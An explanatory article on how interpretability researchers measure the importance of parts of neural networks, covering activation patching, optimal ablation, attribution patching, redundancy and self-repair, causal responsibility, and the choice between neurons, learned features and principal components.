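For the six units, the clean score is 10 and the corrupted score is 7. Inserting C's activation of 1 into the dog run raises C + D from 0 to 1, which reaches the cap, so the score rises to 10 and the fraction is 1. D also restores the whole gap on its own. C and D each had an effect of 0 in the damaging direction.

C and D work like an OR gate, because either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with an AND gate, where both parts are necessary. If the capped term were 3·min(C, D), damaging either unit would remove 3 points, and restoring one would add nothing while the other stayed at 0. Damaging one unit at a time therefore finds the parts of an AND gate, and restoring one at a time finds the parts of an OR gate.

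An effect in a damaged run shows that the unit is necessary to keep the behaviour, while an effect in a restored run shows that inserting the unit's activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other, so a researcher who has time should run both.

A unit can be sufficient in this sense partly because of work that earlier units did. In a made-up example by Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Damaging either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring only the neuron repairs it, because the neuron's stored activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. A picture of the units that pass the restoring test could therefore show the neuron and leave out the head it depends on.

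### Corrupting a prompt with noise

Some researchers damage a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower", instead of finding a second prompt. They then restore activations one at a time. Causal tracing was first done this way, to look for where a language model stores facts.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the key words with similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced words, the peak was barely visible, and across different numbers of restored layers it was two to five times lower than with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave sharper results.

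They also looked for a reason in a smaller version of GPT-2, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" as strongly as they had attended to "Mary" before, which is correct for the new sentence.

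The noise had therefore disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a word, restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the full difference between the two names' logits. When they added noise instead, restoring the same heads recovered only about half of it. They call this evidence tentative. They only tested restoring activations, in models of up to six billion parameters.

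### Deletion and spoofing

The noise experiments show that an ablation can do damage in more than one way, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the input. The replacement may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information, so that they respond as if the input were different, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson think only the deletion reflects the unit's importance, so they look for the replacement that spoofs least.

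Their answer is the constant that does least damage over a set of inputs:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with a, original output)

where L is a loss that measures how far the two outputs differ. On a single input, the best constant would be the unit's actual value, and the damage would always be zero. This substitute therefore makes sense only for a claim about many inputs.

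The optimal constant for C is 0, because it changes no score. On cat images D is 1, so C can take any value from 0 up without changing the score. On all other images C and D are both 0. Replacing C with its mean of 0.1 would therefore add 0.3 to the cat score of every photograph of a lorry, and all of that change is spoofing. The optimal constant for F is 5, so neither zero nor the mean is the right choice for both units.

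No substitute chosen independently of the input does less damage on average than the best constant. If the substitute is random, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each constant it could equal, and that average can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. This applies to replacing an activation with zero, its mean, or its value on a random other input. It doesn't apply to patching, because the paired input shares most of its words with the original, so the substitute can carry information about them.

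In practice, nobody can calculate the constant directly, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with up to 1,000 training steps for each component.

Li and Janson compared the substitutes on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP block at a time. The table gives two measures for each substitute. One is how closely its ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from paired prompts, where 1 is full agreement. The other is the damage from the optimal constant as a percentage of the damage from that substitute, for the median component.

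| Substitute | Agreement with paired prompts | Optimal damage as a share of this damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Value on a random other input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value on a paired input | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, setting the activation to zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. By Li and Janson's argument, the excess is all spoofing, since both substitutes remove the same information. The agreement with paired prompts is evidence only for someone who already trusts patching.

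The choice of replacement can also make the same part of the model look like a nearly complete explanation of a behaviour or a poor one. A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, said to carry out one behaviour. The usual test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. With 1,000 connections kept, replacing the rest with optimal constants did 32% less damage than using paired prompts, 62% less than using means and 88% less than using random other inputs.

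Li and Janson also used optimal constants instead of noise to test factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject of a sentence with a trained constant, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last word. The best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on the middle layers recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore gives a sharper picture of where recall happens, but this doesn't show that the picture is more accurate.

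The optimal constant may not be the correct substitute for every purpose. Training fits it to the task, so it can supply anything that all the task's inputs have in common. If every prompt ends just before a name, replacing a head that only signals "a name comes next" with its optimal constant would lose nothing. Likewise, the constant of 5 gives F an effect of 0, which would mislead someone who wants to know what the network needs to work at all.

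### Attribution patching and its blind spots

Patching every unit quickly becomes impractical, because each activation needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a 1,024-token prompt. Every run would have to be repeated for each new pair of prompts.

Attribution patching, the version of gradient times activation that takes its reference from a second prompt, estimates all the effects at once:

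estimated drop = (a − a*) · ∂S/∂a

The estimate takes one run on each input and one backward pass. With the dog image as the second input, the estimate for each of the six units is 0, the same result as making the replacement. But the estimate relies on sensitivities, so it can miss a unit's effect where the output has saturated.

Kramár and colleagues found that this often happens in attention heads. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position it can attend to, and softmax turns the match scores into attention weights. If two positions have scores of 6 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.998. If patching the first key lowers its score to −2, the weight falls to 0.119. The linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02, because the softmax curve is nearly flat at a score of 6. The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the linear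 estimate only for what comes after them. For all the keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

Estimates can also fail when a unit affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. If replacing a neuron changes the output by 1.00 directly and by −0.90 through a later layer, the total effect is 0.10. If the estimate for the second route is off by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results. The pass that blocks the second route gives the full direct effect.

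This average can overstate the neuron's total effect, but that does little harm if the estimates serve only to make a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the top candidates in order, which removes false positives. To check for missed units, they patch random groups of the remaining ones. In one test on the language model Pythia-12B, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement.

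### Three substitutes on one model

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) directly compare replacement values on a more recent model. They used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. Their main experiments replaced the neurons' activations with values from a paired input, such as "86 + 16 =" in place of "86 + 15 =". They repeated the experiment with means and zeros on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

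The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when both tasks came from the same domain.

| Domain | Paired input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Ablating neurons from one domain caused smaller drops on tasks from another domain with every substitute. The drops were 0.4 to 3.6 points with paired inputs and 0.6 to 0.7 points with means or zeros. The conclusion that tasks in the same domain share neurons therefore doesn't depend on the substitute.

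The amount of damage depends on the replacement value. Values from paired inputs did about two to eight times as much damage as the other substitutes. Formal reasoning suffered most with paired inputs and means, but language suffered most with zeros. Han and colleagues attribute the larger drops to paired inputs being actively misleading, since their values come from problems with different answers. The way the neurons were selected may also have contributed, because attribution patching is designed to find neurons where this replacement has a large effect.

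Han and colleagues prefer paired inputs to zeros and means, which they think can push activations outside their normal range and make it hard to tell a neuron's function from an artefact (citing Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026). But a misleading value does more than remove the neurons' contribution. A drop of 32.9 points measures how far the neurons can steer the model towards a wrong answer, not how much accuracy it loses without them.

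### The Donkey Kong transistors

Even a clean removal does not show what the removed part was for. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, which has 3,510 transistors and belongs to the processor family used in the Apple I and an early Atari console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

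Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that certain transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game depends on a transistor if it needs that operation. Removing any one of these transistors does stop Donkey Kong from starting, but it doesn't follow that running Donkey Kong is the transistor's function. That inference would probably fail if someone tested more games.

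The bed unit that Zhou and colleagues silenced could be mislabelled in the same way. Removing it harmed recognition of youth hostels more than recognition of bedrooms, so anyone who named the unit after the most damaged class would have called it a youth hostel unit, when it actually responds to beds, which are useful evidence for youth hostels.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single operation, for instance by having the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. Testing more behaviours also helps. Han and colleagues ablate the neurons of an addition task and measure the damage on dozens of other tasks to find out whether the neurons matter only for addition. This narrows down which tasks need the neurons, but it doesn't reveal what the neurons compute.

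The distinction matters in practice when people use ablation to repair a model. In *GKnow* (2026), Veloso and Schütze looked for the neurons that produce gender stereotypes in two language models, such as expecting a nurse to be "she". Ablating these neurons also made the models much worse at factual gender, such as matching "woman" with "she". Some bias tests didn't reveal the damage, because a model that can no longer distinguish gender at all can appear less biased.

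## Redundancy: when several activations can each do the job

Ablating C or D alone leaves the cat score at 10, so testing one unit at a time ranks them equal to A, which nothing in the network uses. Testing pairs distinguishes C and D from A, because ablating C and D together lowers the score by 3 points, while ablating A with any other unit lowers it no more than ablating that other unit alone.

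### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit or group is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping it and removing the rest preserves the output. For the 3 points that come from 3·min(1, C + D), there are four cases:

| Units kept | Points |
|---|---|
| C and D | 3 |
| C only | 3 |
| D only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

C and D are each sufficient for these points, but neither is necessary. The pair is both sufficient and necessary. A group can therefore be necessary even though none of its members is, and no ranking of single units by ablation effect can show this.

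Sufficiency also depends on which output is being considered. Keeping C and setting the other five units to zero would give a cat score of 3, so C is sufficient for the capped term but not for the full score of 10.

The smallest set of units that preserves the 3 points contains either C or D, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The smallest set whose removal eliminates the points contains both. With an AND gate, preserving the effect requires both units, and removing either one eliminates it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works out such rules for circuits in general and adds a third type of gate, the adder, whose inputs each contribute their own amount. A drawing of "the smallest circuit" could therefore include one of the pair or both, depending on which test the researcher used.

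### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same problem. According to the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who ablate units assume this theory and face its difficulties.

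A standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's. By the simple counterfactual test, neither throw caused the bottle to break. This is called overdetermination, and it also occurs with C and D on the cat image.

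In the other version of the story, an example of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though only her throw broke the bottle. The equivalent in a network would be a unit G that stays at 0 while C is active and rises to 1 if someone removes C. The activations on an ordinary run distinguish G from D, since D is at 1 and G is at 0.

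Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds the first cause in a case of preemption and misses only the backup, which is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If the backup makes up for all of it, ablating the first cause also changes nothing, and ablation misses both.

It is less clear how often networks are redundant in the strict sense. Mueller points out that engineers can prune trained networks or compress them into smaller ones with little loss, which suggests that single ablations miss more than researchers assume. But he says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

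Mueller argues that some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others, so the units a search misses would not be random. Even if the search misses only a few units, a picture based on single ablations could consistently leave out whatever the network has duplicated most.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one:

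responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If no set of changes would make it decisive, its responsibility is 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, a single voter could change the outcome only if five others had already switched sides, making the result 6–5. Each voter's responsibility for the 11–0 victory is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

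For the six units, the event is "the cat score is at least 10", and the only permitted change is setting a unit to zero.

| Unit | Other changes needed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | No changes would make it decisive | 0 |
| B | None, since removing it lowers the score to 8 | 1 |
| C | One, removing D | 1/2 |
| D | One, removing C | 1/2 |
| E | No changes would make it decisive | 0 |
| F | None, since removing it lowers the score to 5 | 1 |

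Unlike single ablation, this separates C and D from A. The reference state still matters, because F would get 0 if the permitted change set it to its average of 5.

Responsibility measures how close a unit is to being decisive, not how much it contributes. B's responsibility is twice C's, although B supplies 2 points and C has a Shapley share of 1.5. Responsibility also depends on the score threshold. For the event "the cat score is at least 8", B's responsibility falls to 0. Removing B alone leaves the score at exactly 8, and any other removal that lowers the score takes it below 8 even with B present, so removing B never changes whether the event occurs.

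In the story where Suzy's rock arrives first, Chockler and Halpern give Billy a responsibility of 0 if the model of the situation records which rock hit the bottle. Suzy's responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on which alternatives we allow. If we allow the case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still fails to hit the bottle, as it actually did, her throw is decisive without any other change, and she gets 1. If we rule this case out because Billy's aim is perfect, her throw is decisive only if someone also stops Billy from throwing, and she gets 1/2.

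Researchers who ablate a unit in a network face a similar choice. They can hold every other unit at its value from the intact run, which measures the ablated unit's direct effect, or let later units respond, which measures its total effect. Holding a backup unit at its usual value shows what the ablated unit was contributing, but it may put the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

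### Searching for sets

Ablating units in combination can reveal redundancy, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B contain 86,016 MLP neurons, which form about 3.7 billion pairs. Even testing every pair would miss cases where three units back one another up. Chockler and Halpern also prove that calculating responsibility exactly is computationally hard in general.

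Restoring activations one at a time, as in activation patching, finds C and D without testing pairs. Mueller recommends a version that doesn't need matched prompts. It ablates each unit where the unit is active, injects a high activation where the unit is inactive, and keeps the unit if either change affects the behaviour. However, most circuit-finding methods only damage a good run, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that this cannot recover a whole OR gate.

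One can check for preemption by removing the units already found and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits that represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, the same search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour once the original circuit was removed. The paper notes that a backup could be spread over a much larger set of connections or need a different search, but the result is still evidence against assuming that every circuit has a compact backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method designed to recover backups.

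### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts. One of the groups they found promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an", and it is small enough for researchers to have tested every combination of its neurons. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial".

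The group has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To test whether it was necessary, Shilov and colleagues set all six to zero on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones. The median was 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. To test whether the group was sufficient, they kept the six and removed the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was 0.053. The group is close to sufficient for what those six layers contribute, though the rest of the model was still running.

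They then tried all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers still removed. The table shows the mean KL divergence for some of the subsets.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
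| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Ranking by single ablation would score all six neurons near zero, including the strongest. If we count the behaviour as intact while the divergence stays below 0.5, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 each have a responsibility of 1/2, because once either is removed, removing the other breaks the behaviour.

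Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. They chose the 100 prompts because the group had already passed both tests on them, so the figures describe how the group works in those cases but don't measure how often it works.

The figures also don't show whether the neurons are redundant or just have effects that add up, the distinction Mueller draws. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, the right word leads by 5 logits, and each of six neurons raises that lead by 1.5. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 3.5, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. Removing all six leaves the right word trailing by 4, which gives a divergence of about 4. None of these neurons replaces another, but each looks dispensable because the probabilities hardly change while the model is confident. Measured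 by the difference in logits, each neuron would have an effect of 1.5.

Other groups are less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as a file called "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The other six can't make up for its loss, so its responsibility is 1. Redundancy therefore varies between groups of neurons in a language model and has to be measured for each one.

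### Self-repair

The neurons in the "an" group are active at the same time, like C and D. Other units change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing, which researchers call self-repair. In an early example, from work on indirect object identification, researchers ablated the name mover heads and found that other heads began to copy the right name instead. They called these heads backup name movers and suspected that dropout had produced them, because it randomly silences parts of the network during training and so favours networks with spare capacity.

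In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of the ablation. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

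In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 caused the attention block in layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also did so less once an earlier layer had stopped pushing it up. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

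Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

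### Repairs without a backup

Measured self-repair can be positive even when no other unit has taken over the ablated unit's job. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives a self-repair of 0.7, which is the amount of the head's effect that the neuron had been cancelling.

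Rushing and Nanda found many neurons of this kind. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

Normalisation produces another kind of repair. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more:

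change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, although no later unit has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure only a rough indication. Setting a head to zero can change the size of the stream more than other replacements do. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding S fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

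More recent work suggests that counterweights are part of how these models normally run:

- Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, with no ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The pattern was absent at the start of training and strengthened as training went on. When the researchers intervened on one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.
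- *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. In indirect object identification, all seven of the heads that followed the paper's proposed law were counterweights.

These results don't rule out real backups. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they can do the job themselves. One explanation is that an early layer marks a task as unfinished and the first capable head completes it, leaving nothing for later heads to do. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative and mention evidence against it, including that some basic types of attention head don't seem to be self-repaired at all.

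### Whether a picture should show the backup

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produced an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that would have compensated. In a picture of how the network reached its answer on one input, it seems right to credit the layer that produced the answer. An inactive backup contributed nothing to it, just as Billy's rock did nothing to the bottle. But C and D were both active, so showing only one would be arbitrary. The picture should include both and mark them as interchangeable.

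A picture meant to guide an intervention also needs to show backup units. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a certain answer could ablate the unit that produces it, but another unit might then produce the same answer. The picture should distinguish active units from backups, because confirming each role would take a different test.

Often there will be no particular backup unit to draw, because the compensating neurons may differ from prompt to prompt, or the compensation may come from normalisation instead of a unit. In these cases the picture could give two numbers for the ablated unit, such as a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2. The gap shows that the rest of the network responds to the ablation, without attributing the response to a unit that might not have been involved.

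A counterweight belongs in the picture for another reason, its effect on the output of the intact network. If it were shown as a backup, a viewer would expect it to support the answer, but it works against the answer. Rushing and Nanda also warn that a response that appears only under ablation may be an artefact. It is safer to call a unit a backup if it also does the job on some ordinary prompts, as the backup name movers do.

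## Choosing the unit: neurons, groups, directions and learned features

C and D each score 0 when ablated alone, but as a single unit they have an ablation effect of 3 points and rank above B. Researchers can choose neurons, groups of neurons, whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or directions that mix many neurons as their units, and each choice can produce a different ranking of the same network's parts.

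### Features and superposition

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a pointed ear. If every feature had its own neuron, ranking the neurons would also rank the features. Two things can prevent this.

Ranking neurons individually can understate the importance of a feature spread over many of them. Suppose a hundred neurons each add 0.1 to a cat score when a pointed ear appears, and a single neuron adds 2 when whiskers appear. The whisker neuron ranks first, although the ear neurons together add 10.

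A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to split such neurons into narrower parts, gives examples from a small Gemma language model. One neuron responds to web-page styling and to conversational prose, and another to chemical, biological and software-related passages. Averaging either neuron's importance score over a dataset would combine its effects on unrelated kinds of text.

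A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two activations could represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Ranking the two activations can't show which of the three features matters most.

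*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has no more features than neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) make both neurons polysemantic, even though the features are perpendicular and don't interfere. A researcher could separate them by choosing new axes.

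### Privileged coordinates

Whether neurons are sensible units depends partly on whether the network treats its coordinates differently from any other set of axes. Suppose a layer of two neurons outputs (1, 1), and the next step only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up. We could rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the same output becomes (0, 1.41), and adjust the next weights to compensate. The network would give the same answers, but the two coordinates would no longer tie when ranked by size, and the second would rank first.

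The output of a ReLU depends on the choice of axes, because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with the coordinates.

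In a transformer, the activations of MLP neurons have a privileged basis because a nonlinear function is applied to each one separately. The MLP block then multiplies these activations by an output projection matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. These operations do not favour any particular axes, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate of the block's output to be meaningful. The residual stream's axes may not be completely arbitrary in practice, however, since massive activations always appear in the same few dimensions.

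### Sparse autoencoder features

If features don't line up with neurons, one can try to learn their directions from data. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x = W_dec f + b_pre + error

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and training sets the matrices W and constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation. The aim of training is to keep the error small with only a few features active at once.

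The error is the part of the activations that the features don't capture. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.4, 4). The error is (0.6, 0), only 12% of the length of x. But if the cat logit is 5 times the first number, the error contributes 3 of its 15 points. A picture that shows only features leaves out those 3 points, and a viewer can't tell how much is missing.

Arora and colleagues list two further problems. In feature splitting, a larger SAE may replace one "cat" feature with separate features for tabbies and Siamese cats, which lowers the score of each. In absorption, a general feature does not activate on inputs where a more specific one activates in its place. A feature's rank therefore depends on the SAE as well as on the original network.

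### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Many researchers adopted SAEs because they believed circuits built from neurons would be too large to read. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. For each kind, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They then replaced the activations of all other units of that type with their means and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

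With m as the difference between the logits of the correct and wrong verb forms, they calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that all units of that type are at their means. If these three values are 3.6, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should be close to 0.

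Circuits built from MLP activations before the output projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's outputs. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs, which made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations' privileged basis explains the difference. Both belong to the same MLP blocks, so the gap comes from the coordinates and not from a different part of the model.

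SAE features still had a small advantage when units were scored with integrated gradients. The advantage disappeared with RelP, and about 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect results on both tests. The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit of features could include the SAE error as an extra unit if the error scored high enough.

The same approach worked for a question that requires the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Both tasks are narrow, though. The results show that small sets of neurons can account for some behaviours, but they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

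### The case for principal components

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion for AlexNet, an early image classifier. They compare neurons with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most over a dataset. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

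In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. This gap is partly due to how principal components are defined, since no other 42 directions could capture more variance. Dey and colleagues therefore removed directions one after another and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

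The study also tested whether people could make sense of the directions. Each of 22 participants saw two rows of images for a principal component or a neuron. One row was ordered by activation and the other was shuffled, and the participant had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer.

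Variance, however, also ignores the later layers, so it ranks A above C and D in the six-unit example. If B and E vary independently of cats, the first principal component mixes A, C and D in the proportions 10:1:1. Setting this component to zero on the cat image lowers the score by 3 points, so the component passes an ablation test even though it consists mostly of A, an idle unit. A fairer comparison would choose the neurons by attribution, as Arora and colleagues did.

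The two results are also compatible, because describing everything that varies in a layer may take thousands of neurons even if a single behaviour depends on a few hundred. The case for using directions is therefore stronger when drawing a whole layer than when drawing one behaviour.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, give another reason to try more than one kind of unit. They compared neurons with learned directions in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. People found ResNet50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when the units were learned directions, but not when they were neurons, because ResNet50's features were less closely aligned with its neurons.

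### Whether most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. His best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

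The researcher in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* proposes that a neuron starts with one concept during training and then adds related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. The article describes a language neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The first and last concepts in such a chain look unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

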